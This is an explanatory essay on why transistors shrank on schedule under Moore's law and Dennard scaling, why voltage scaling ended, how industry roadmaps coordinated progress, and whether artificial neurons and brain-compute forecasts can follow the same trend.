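# Moore's Law and Brain-Like Hardware: Why Transistors Shrank on Schedule and Whether Artificial Neurons Can Follow

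## Moore's law, artificial neurons and the forecast that joins them

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components that can be put on a computer chip at the lowest cost per component doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965 with a doubling time of one year, and lengthened that to two years in 1975. Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the falling cost of computing to estimate when a cheap machine will match the human brain. Some also expect brain-like hardware, which uses artificial neurons in place of ordinary circuits, to improve on the same schedule. Whether that is reasonable depends on why transistors shrank and how many of those reasons apply to artificial neurons.

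### What Moore counted

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon carrying many transistors, other components such as resistors, and the wiring between them. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that the first version of the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft used 4,100 early chips, each containing only one logic gate, a circuit that turned three yes-or-no inputs into a single output.

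Manufacturers make chips by lithography, a process close to printing. They project light through a patterned mask onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and chemical steps then add or remove material where the pattern allows. They repeat this with different masks, then cut the wafer into separate chips. Printing many components takes about as long as printing a few, so extra components cost almost nothing provided the chips work. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A small misalignment or a few stray atoms can ruin a chip, and a chip with more components has more places to fail.

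In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore pointed out that adding components to a simple circuit cuts the cost of each one almost in proportion, because the same silicon in the same package carries more of them. Beyond some number, falling yield outweighs the saving and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

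Moore based his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 on little evidence. Brooks finds four real data points in the published graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965. Another point, for 1959, represents a single component from before integrated circuits existed. (The Computer History Museum's *1965*, describing the internal paper behind the article, counts five points between 1959 and 1964.) Ten more doublings from 64 give 65,536, which is close to Moore's figure.

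Moore checked that 65,000 components would fit. At the tolerances manufacturers had already reached, they needed only about a quarter of a square inch, and existing optical methods could print them. He expected integration to change analog circuits, which work with continuously varying signals, less radically than digital ones, because capacitors and inductors store energy in a volume and large ones cannot shrink without storing less. Some artificial neurons are analog circuits, so this is also a reason for caution about extending the law to them.

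Moore wrote in the article that "only the engineering effort is needed" to raise yields. No physical law keeps yields below 100%, so raising them called for no fundamental research. The line can be read as saying that progress would need no invention, but it does not cover making components smaller.

To double the number of components in a given area, engineers must shrink each one to about 71% of its former length and width, since 0.71 squared is about a half. Brooks calculates that after 25 such steps, the equipment works with details about 5,800 times finer, and the same area holds some 33 million times as many components.

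The number of components per chip was still doubling annually by 1975, when Moore broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Sixteen doublings since 1959 had multiplied the number by about 65,000. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the chip to wiring and insulation and more to working components. Area contributed a little over four of the sixteen doublings, finer lines five, and cleverness nearly seven.

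Moore expected the gains from design cleverness to run out. The densest memory design of the day, the charge-coupled device, needed no electrical contacts inside its array, and he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines, continuing at their old pace, would by themselves double the number of components per chip about every 1.7 years. Expecting little more from cleverness, he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the origin of the famous two-year figure.

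### Neurons, synapses and neuromorphic chips

According to the Computer History Museum, the engineer Carver Mead named Moore's law. He was also an early writer on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the nervous system.

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes the standard picture in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other neurons, which raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. A narrow gap, the synapse, separates the axon from the next cell. The spike releases chemicals that cross the gap and shift the next cell's voltage. The size of that shift is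 the strength, or weight, of the synapse, and it changes with the past activity of both cells. These strengths probably store much of what a brain remembers.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It is softer than its wide use suggests. It comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, shows that four brains with that much spread support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains gave 61 to 73 billion, with no agreed reason for the difference. Synapse totals are rougher again, because researchers get them by multiplying an uncertain number of neurons by an uncertain number of connections per neuron. Most of those that Carlsmith collects fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The power supply is the striking part: the whole organ runs on about 20 watts, as Wang (2026) notes in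 *How does the brain do more with less energy?*

A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses and keeps memory next to computation. Its basic unit is usually a spiking neuron, which adds up its inputs over time and sends a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. An artificial synapse is the stored strength of one connection between two such neurons. Keeping memory close matters because moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. Adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

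Hardware that imitates the brain's layout does not automatically match its energy efficiency. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* cites an earlier test in which a four-chip SpiNNaker board ran 10,000 neurons and 4 million synapses on just under 2 watts. At the same power per synapse, a machine with 10^14 synapses would draw about 50 megawatts.

### Reading a date off the curve

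The best-known forecasts of brain-like computing power come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both estimate how many operations per second are needed to do the brain's work, plot how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought over time, and extend the curve until it reaches that estimate.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each comparable detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so Moravec estimated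 that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He thought machines with that power would make economic sense at about $1,000 and expected them before 2030.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, though, so Deep Blue's win is consistent with the estimate but doesn't really test it.

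The estimate had already risen a hundredfold. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls starting in the 1970s with 10^12 operations per second, based on a count of switching events. Comparing the retina and brain by number of neurons raised this to 10^13 in the 1980s, and comparing them by volume raised it to 10^14 in the 1990s. The expected date for an affordable machine hardly changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster than Moravec had assumed.

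In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil instead counted the brain's connections. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Extending a curve through 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and another technology to continue the curve. He also assumed that, from 2000 onward, the arithmetic of neural connections would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary computing, particularly on partly analog circuits resembling the brain's own. He estimated that this brought the date forward by about six years.

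Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even if the estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by orders of magnitude, the forecast date would move by relatively few years. This is right if computing power grows fast enough, because a thousandfold error is only ten doublings. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gave 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do, and 10^19 for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. Closing that gap would take ten years if computing power doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years.

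An error in the doubling time changes the forecast at least as much. Moravec put the computing power available to robotics researchers in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. That happens around 2016 if power doubles every year, in 2024 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubles every two years.

Prices from 2020 allow a rough comparison, although instructions, calculations and the floating-point operations now used to measure chips are different units. Carlsmith lists a processor that performed about 10^14 floating-point operations per second for about $10,000. That was ten times Moravec's target price, but his forecast had a decade left to run and looked on track. Kurzweil's forecast looked behind schedule, because three years before its date $1,000 bought only about a two-thousandth of the computing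 power it required.

### What such a date predicts

If both halves of the method are sound, the forecast date is when a certain amount of arithmetic becomes cheap, but that amount is also uncertain. Carlsmith judged 10^15 operations per second more likely than not to be enough for the tasks a human brain performs, found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These figures estimate what would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks would build another one like it. The study may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it won't give the smallest number that would do.

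Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected much of the software to come from studying the brain's design. Moravec emphasized hardware more, writing in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the growth of computing power determines how fast intelligent machines develop. Even so, his *Rise of the Robots* gives computers of 100 trillion instructions per second until 2050 to start rivalling human intelligence, about twenty years after they become cheap. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, a forecast that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says he has repeated many times.

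Neither calculation includes the computing needed to train a modern machine-learning system. Developers have to train a system before they can run it, and training takes far more computing. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label one picture, while training it took about 10^19. A machine also needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it, or its arithmetic units sit idle.

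A conventional processor that performs 10^14 instructions per second would satisfy Moravec's forecast without containing any artificial neurons. That speed equals 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. The forecast therefore does not establish that the number of artificial neurons will grow at the pace of Moore's law.

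### Three claims to test

That further argument usually runs from the history of the transistor, and it contains three claims:

- Shrinking transistors followed a repeatable recipe.
- Following the recipe needed little creativity.
- The same growth can be expected of artificial neurons.

People who make the argument often call the history of the transistor "mechanistic", but the word is ambiguous. In this report, a process is mechanistic if each step specifies the next, so that engineers who have finished one generation of chips already know how to make the following one. A process is predictable in aggregate if its overall rate is regular, whether or not anyone knows where the next improvement will come from. For example, an insurer can forecast next year's deaths fairly well without knowing who will die.

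The forecasters' own accounts support the weaker property. Kurzweil wrote that every point on the growth curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and found it remarkable that such a chaotic process produced smooth trends. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why chips would soon stop improving. By his account, solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and money moved them into production once the need became acute. If he was right, there was a recipe of sorts, but part of it was keeping a stock of inventions ready. Moore's 1975 figures are stronger evidence against the idea that creativity hardly mattered, since cleverness accounted for nearly seven of the sixteen doublings.

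The claim about artificial neurons could fail even if the other two were true. A recipe for shrinking switches may not work on a device that has to hold a finely graded synaptic strength or connect to thousands of others. It is also less clear what should double. Moore could measure progress by counting components because a transistor only has to switch reliably. Artificial neurons are just as easy to count, but the count measures progress only if each one reproduces what makes a real neuron useful, which neuroscientists have not settled.

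## Why a smaller transistor was a better transistor

For about thirty years, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cut its power consumption. Few machines behave like this. A half-size engine delivers less power and, as Brooks points out, a half-gallon milk container cannot hold a gallon. The transistor was an exception because a digital signal keeps its meaning when it gets weaker, and because engineers found a way to reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltages together without changing how it behaves.

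### Half a pile of sand

A digital circuit treats a signal only as 0 or 1. Designers pick a voltage above which a signal counts as 1 and a lower voltage below which it counts as 0. They leave a wide gap between the two voltages so that a small disturbance cannot turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. This convention, called the digital abstraction, makes the exact size of a signal irrelevant.

Brooks compares a digital signal to a pile of sand on a table, where all that matters is whether there is a pile. Halving the sand three times still leaves a pile. But if the number of grains mattered, with 600 grains standing for the number 600, halving the sand even once would change what it represented. Analog circuits, including some artificial neurons, use the size of a signal to carry information, so their designers cannot halve it so freely.

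Chip components are laid out on a flat surface, so their number grows with the square of the equipment's precision. In Brooks's example of 25 doublings, details about 5,800 times finer were therefore enough for 33.6 million times as many components.

The sand pile analogy doesn't explain why manufacturers halved the size of components instead of jumping straight to a quarter or a sixteenth. Brooks attributes this to yield. Each doubling takes 29% off a component's length and width, so it requires more exact alignment and purer materials. The digital abstraction made shrinking possible, but the equipment limited how fast it could happen. In 1971 the smallest details on Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, measured 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). By 2017 the industry's nominal figure was 10 nanometres, a thousand times smaller. That is 20 cuts of 29% in 46 years, or one every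 2.3 years.

### The 1974 recipe

A weaker signal can still be valid, but this does not make a smaller switch faster or cooler. Engineers achieved that by following rules known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) sets out these rules.

Nearly all digital chips use a type of transistor called a MOSFET. Current flows between two regions of silicon, the source and the drain, through a strip called the channel. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. In the most common variety, a positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons into the channel and lets current flow. The gate voltage at which the transistor turns on is its threshold voltage.

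This device stops working properly if only its length and width shrink. The source and drain are each surrounded by a zone that is empty of mobile charge. When the channel is very short, the drain's zone reaches under the gate and weakens the gate's control, so the transistor turns on at too low a voltage. Dennard and colleagues solved this by dividing every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor, k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. The empty zones then shrink in proportion to the rest of the device.

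Voltage and distance fall by the same factor, so the electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same. Electrons move at the same speed but travel a shorter distance. The current through a transistor of a given shape varies with the square of the voltage and inversely with the thickness of the insulator, so it is multiplied by 1/k² × k, or 1/k. Capacitance, the charge needed to raise a part's voltage by one volt, varies with area divided by thickness, so it is also multiplied by 1/k. The remaining rules follow from these.

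| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | One generation, k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Concentration of impurities | k | 1.4 |
| Voltage (V) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current (I) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance (C) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay (VC/I) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor (VI) | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

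In a typical generation, k was about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors and draws 50 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size holds 196 million. Each has 0.71 times the delay and draws half the power, so the chip still draws 50 watts. The energy per switching event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³, to 0.36 of its old value. With the same power and cooling, the new chip can perform about 2.7 times as many switching events per second.

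Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with a k of 5, equivalent to nearly five ordinary generations at once. They built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick, and designed the channels to be 5 micrometres and 1 micrometre long. When they plotted the smaller device on voltage and current scales reduced fivefold, its curves closely matched those of the larger one. They thought the currents matched so exactly partly by luck, since they were unsure of the channel length. Electrons also moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily doped silicon, but both errors were small for such a large reduction in size.

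The idea had precedents. Moore observed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, according to *Computing beyond Moore's Law*. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley on scaling this kind of transistor.

On paper, Dennard scaling comes close to being mechanistic in the sense defined earlier. Given one working transistor, it specifies the size, voltage and doping of the next, but not how to manufacture it. The 20-nanometre insulator was hard to make reliably, and much of the 1974 paper describes a way to avoid it. The first demonstration of the scaling rules depended on a newer manufacturing technique, ion implantation, which fires impurity atoms into the silicon. This let the team use a 35-nanometre insulator and still expect about the same speed and power.

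Wires did not benefit in the same way. When a wire's length falls by a factor of k and its cross-section by k², its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, so a signal takes just as long to cross it, even though the transistors at either end are k times faster. The current also becomes k times more concentrated, which can damage the wire. Dennard and colleagues considered these problems minor for the circuits of their day, but expected them to become significant at widths of around a micrometre. The problems matter for artificial neurons, which need far more connections than ordinary logic gates do.

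### How closely the industry followed it

Manufacturers did not follow the rules strictly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would work with existing systems. Manufacturers could keep the voltage there because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws significant power only while it is switching. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar chip of the older kind, a one-time saving that made up for the missing voltage cuts.

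From the mid-1990s, the supply voltage fell roughly in proportion to the smallest details on the chip, from 5 volts at 500 nanometres to about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. Power per unit area still rose about thirtyfold, mainly because designers raised the speed of the clock, the signal that sets the pace of a processor's steps, faster than the recipe allowed. Shrinking alone would have made the clock about 1.4 times faster per generation. Designers roughly doubled its speed each generation, largely by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that signals had to pass through fewer gates in a row during each tick.

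Over five generations, doubling multiplies clock speed by 32, while a factor of 1.4 multiplies it by about 5. A forecaster who assumed that clock speed rose simply because transistors shrank would have mistaken gains from design for gains from shrinking. The design gains also used up the available cooling. By the mid-2000s, processors had reached the practical limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts per processor.

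### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor below its threshold voltage is not completely off. Electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies, and the gate holds them back with an energy barrier. A few always have enough energy to get over it, and the current they carry is called subthreshold leakage. Lowering the gate voltage raises the barrier and cuts this current exponentially. Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*, give the standard formula for the gate voltage that changes the current tenfold:

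S = ln(10) × (k_B T / q) × (1 + C_s / C_ins)

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature, and q is the charge of an electron. The last bracket, which compares the capacitance of the silicon with that of the insulator, cannot be less than 1 in an ordinary transistor. The rest of the formula comes to about 60 millivolts at room temperature, so even an ideal transistor of this type needs about that much for each tenfold change in current.

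The 60 millivolts depend on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce them. A threshold voltage of 0.42 volts is seven steps of 60 millivolts, so with no voltage on the gate, the leakage is a ten-millionth of the current at the threshold. One generation of scaling lowers the threshold to 0.30 volts, or five steps, and the leakage rises a hundredfold. The next generation raises it by about another thirtyfold. Dennard and colleagues had described this flaw at the start, writing in 1974 that subthreshold behaviour "does not scale as desired". The industry could still follow the recipe for decades because such increases do no harm while leakage is a negligible part of a chip's power.

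They also considered the obvious remedy of lowering the temperature by the same factor as the voltage. For their fivefold reduction, the chip would have to run at about 60 degrees above absolute zero. Electrons move much more easily through silicon that cold, so the rule for current would no longer hold.

Once the threshold voltage stops falling, the supply voltage must soon stop falling too, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Chips can run at lower voltages if users accept slower speeds, but De, Vangal and Krishnamurthy (2017), of Intel, explain that the energy per operation falls only until the supply is close to the threshold. Below that point it rises again, because each operation takes so long that the transistors leak more energy than the lower voltage saves.

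In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) wrote that the recipe for fast chips stopped working at the 90-nanometre process node. A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing, and its name was already only a loose guide to size, since gates at this node were 50 to 70 nanometres long. The supply voltage was 1 to 1.2 volts, and lowering it and the threshold voltage any further would have increased total power for the same performance. By then designers deliberately accepted some leakage. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that a chip uses the least total power when its leakage power is about 30% of its switching power.

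The gate insulator was leaking too. *The High-k Solution*, by Intel's Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), describes how it had thinned from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, or five atoms. Electrons can pass straight through a layer this thin, an effect called tunnelling. The leakage became noticeable in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times greater in those made two years later. Intel therefore kept the same thickness for the next node. In 2007 it switched to a thicker, hafnium-based layer that lets the gate's electric field through more easily.

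A better insulator stopped much of the tunnelling, but no insulator can get an ordinary transistor below 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Going lower requires a different way of switching. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) cites a laboratory device that needed only 2.3 millivolts. Awale and colleagues simulated one that needs 15, but at room temperature its "on" current is only about 100 times its "off" current. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) gives the target for nodes beyond 2030 as a ratio of ten million, with a swing of just under 65 millivolts per tenfold change. A conventional transistor needs at least 0.42 volts to reach that ratio, because it takes seven tenfold steps of at least 60 millivolts each.

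### Denser but no faster

Shrinking transistors works much less well if the supply voltage stays constant, as Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006. If transistors and wires still shrink by a factor of k and the circuit still runs k times faster, each transistor uses the same power as before. Since each takes up half the area, power per unit area doubles with every generation.

Holding the clock speed constant solves only part of the problem. The energy per switching event now falls by a factor of k instead of k³, while the number of transistors per unit area still rises by k². At the same clock speed and level of activity, power per unit area therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Designers have to lower the voltage a little and accept some loss of speed, or leave more of the chip idle at any moment.

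*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) shows that clock speeds reached 3 to 4 gigahertz (billions of ticks per second) in the early 2000s and stayed there for nearly two decades. Transistor counts kept growing, from over 100 million per processor in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (Aimone, 2017) similarly reports that nominal feature size fell from about 65 nanometres to less than 10 over the decade to 2017, while heat limited common processors to about 4 gigahertz.

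Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This raises the total number of operations per second, but as Brooks notes, it does not speed up a simple program by the same amount, because the program cannot simply be spread across them. In the 2006 paper, Dennard and colleagues projected that two more generations could fit four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power, with each one about 32% faster. Under the 1974 rules, each would have been about twice as fast. Even the 32% gain depended on engineers being able to control the random variation between transistors.

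Dennard scaling was necessary for getting more transistors and more speed together. After it ended, the number of transistors still grew about a hundredfold, because designers stopped raising the clock speed. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post, argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That is right if every transistor keeps switching at an ever higher rate.

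The end was broadly foreseeable. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* describes a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, who expected both kinds of leakage to remain manageable until 2004. Their guidelines ended that year, so this was not quite a forecast of when trouble would begin. The industry's shared roadmaps, however, were far too optimistic about clock speed and supply voltage until 2005, according to the same comment, and the 2007 edition cut those figures sharply. The roadmaps did describe the figures as targets, not firm predictions.

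### What the recipe depended on

A unit can be shrunk repeatedly only over a range in which its signal has no minimum size. For the transistor, that range was narrower than Brooks's sand pile analogy suggests. Between the conventional device of 1974 and the 90-nanometre node, transistors became 70 to 100 times shorter, but their operating voltage fell only about twelvefold, from 12–15 volts to little more than 1. Brooks places the limit of shrinking at details of about 5 nanometres, or some 20 silicon atoms, below which quantum effects start to dominate. Voltage reached its own limit more than a decade before manufacturers reached that size. An artificial neuron built from digital circuits starts from the voltages that transistors have already reached, so it cannot repeat their fall from 15 volts to 1.

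The recipe also needed a single change that improved density, speed and energy efficiency together. Until the mid-2000s, finer printing did this, so a company that invested in it did not have to choose between the three or solve a separate problem for each. Since then, finer printing has mainly increased density, with smaller energy savings, and further speed has had to come from elsewhere. For artificial neurons, the equivalent test is whether a smaller synapse is also faster, uses less energy and stores its strength at least as precisely.

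Finally, the cost of making a chip must not depend on the number of parts. Twenty-five doublings replace one component with 33.6 million, and a machine that placed one per second would need 388 days to place them. Lithography prints them all together. This condition did not depend on voltage, so it still held after Dennard scaling ended and let transistor counts keep rising after clock speeds had stalled. It also carries over most directly to artificial neurons, since manufacturers can print a digital neuron with the same equipment as any other circuit.

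## How the industry kept to a schedule, and how much invention it took

Because every part of a chip is printed at once, a chip with more transistors need not cost more to make. Finer printing processes kept arriving every two or three years because companies agreed on what the next generation should look like, raced each other to reach it, and spent more on research as they went. Overall growth in transistor counts was therefore fairly predictable, but the individual steps took a great deal of invention, and some came many years late.

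### A date to aim for

Memory chips set the pace from the 1970s to the 1990s. The main type, DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), serves as a computer's working memory. The first DRAM, in 1970, held 1,024 bits (Flamm 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). Each later generation typically held four times as many bits and arrived three years after the last. Manufacturers usually tried a new process on DRAM first because it repeats one small cell many times, which makes it simple to design. New lithography equipment came on the same three-year cycle.

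A shared date was useful because no company could build a new generation of chips alone. A toolmaker spends years developing a machine and needs chipmakers to be ready for it when it goes on sale. A memory maker needs all its tools to improve together, since one coarse step can cancel the gains from the others. A computer designer has to plan a machine's memory before the chips for it exist. Flamm describes the result as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". On this account, companies kept to the timetable because they expected every competitor to do so, even if a different pace would have earned them more had nobody else been following it.

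Memory makers that misjudged the timetable lost sales to rivals. Production costs fell quickly as volume grew, so the first company to sell a new generation could cut its prices before rivals arrived. For the 64K generation (65,536 bits), most American makers tried to include improvements meant for the next one. They ran into unforeseen problems and reached the market almost two years after the Japanese makers, who had only refined their 16K designs. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

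In that contest, companies that made modest refinements beat more ambitious ones, which is some evidence for the view that progress needed little creativity. But the Japanese companies had also just finished a four-year joint research programme, and their government had paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost.

### The roadmaps

The American industry responded by coordinating its own research. In 1987 it formed a consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department paid half of its budget of $200 million a year. In 1992 the industry's trade association sponsored the first of a series of technology roadmaps. The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) followed in 1994 and 1997. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined from 1998, and the series became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2015.

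Kyu explains in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that each edition covered the next 15 years, or five generations of three years each. Groups of specialists listed what each generation would need, such as the size of a memory cell or the thickness of an insulator, and coloured each entry by readiness. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one. A block of red entries became known as the "red brick wall". Companies were expected to pay for work on the nearest two generations, while universities, government laboratories and consortia led the search for ways to make the fifth.

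The specialists could fill in these tables because Dennard scaling let them calculate what a smaller transistor would require and where existing methods would stop working. They did not prescribe solutions, and Kyu suggests they wanted to avoid biasing the search. The roadmaps were largely a schedule of problems. If engineers could have worked out how to make each generation of transistors from the one before, the tables would have had no red entries.

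The forecasts for the area of a DRAM cell show how well this worked. Kyu compiled the targets from successive editions, and those for 2013 changed as follows:

| Edition | Cell area expected in 2013 (square micrometres) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 |

The 2001 target, set 12 years ahead, was within 13% of the figure in the 2013 edition, while the 2011 target, set only two years ahead, was a third too small. The table suggests that the industry's general direction was easier to predict than its next step, though one good long-range forecast may have been partly luck. In 2001 the red brick wall for cell size was at 2013. Researchers had a solution by 2007, a radical change in the transistor's structure, and it was ready for mass production by 2013.

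New process nodes also arrived at uneven intervals. By Kyu's dates, microprocessors reached the five nodes after the 350-nanometre one of March 1995 at gaps of 34, 21, 21, 34 and 20 months, an average of 26. The 250-nanometre node arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap required, and in 1997 the planners called for the next one two years after it. In 1999 they expected a return to three-year gaps, but manufacturers introduced the 130-nanometre node after two.

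### Wrong in both directions

The roadmaps' largest errors were in predicting clock speed. Up to 2000, the planners assumed that it would double with every generation. Clock speeds stopped rising in the early 2000s, but in the 2005 edition the planners still projected growth of about 17% a year, enough to double clock speed in a little over four years. They cut the projected rate to 8% in 2007 and to about 4% in 2011, at which doubling would take nearly 18 years.

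The planners understood the physics, and the 2001 edition described the leakage problem, but they did not list a processor's maximum power as a separate limit on clock speed until 2007. Because the figures were also targets, it is hard to tell how far they believed them.

The planners were too pessimistic about density at about the same time. In 1999 they warned that shrinking could stop at around 100 nanometres by 2005, and in 2001 they brought that date forward to 2003. But manufacturers were selling processors made at the 90-nanometre node in 2004. A forecaster who trusted the roadmaps in 2001 would have overestimated speed and worried too much about transistor counts.

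Prices were less regular than either. Flamm reports that DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, 20% a year from 1985 to 1994, and 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998. Over ten years, a 20% annual fall would make memory about nine times cheaper, while a 64% fall would make it about 27,000 times cheaper. Flamm expected the fastest rate to be temporary, because new nodes and better designs could explain declines of only about 40% a year. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated computing power per dollar, so this variation matters more to their forecasts than the steadier growth in transistor counts.

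### Paying for each generation

The equipment for each generation also cost more. Kyu puts the cost of a chip factory at $14 billion in 2015 and says it had doubled about every four years for decades. At that rate, a factory 40 years earlier would have cost about $14 million.

Higher output kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon nearly constant for decades, even as lithography tools became more expensive. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack writes that these tools cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier but patterned wafers 100 times as fast. Mack also reports that yields rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, and that larger wafers let each tool process more chips at once.

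By 2015 that balance was breaking down. Over the previous decade, the cost per square centimetre had risen by about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so the cost of each transistor still fell by about 17% a year. If the cost per square centimetre kept rising at 10% a year, the saving would disappear once the area of a transistor shrank by less than about 9% a year. Mack thought 2015 might be the year transistors stopped getting cheaper.

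Rising costs also reduced the number of companies that could keep up. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, makes chips that other companies design, so it can spread the cost of a factory over many customers. Companies that both designed and manufactured chips had to fill their factories with their own products, and many could no longer afford the newest equipment.

### Why the pace was so steady

People who have studied Moore's law disagree about what kept it on schedule. Mack argues that nothing about it was inevitable and that it became a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers and companies, afraid of falling behind, worked to keep it going.

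The historian Cyrus Mody compares two further explanations in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* David Brock, also a historian, likens Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. In his view, the leading companies and institutions in effect legislated it, because thousands of interdependent process steps have to change together and everyone needs a common target. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, holds that the growth is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

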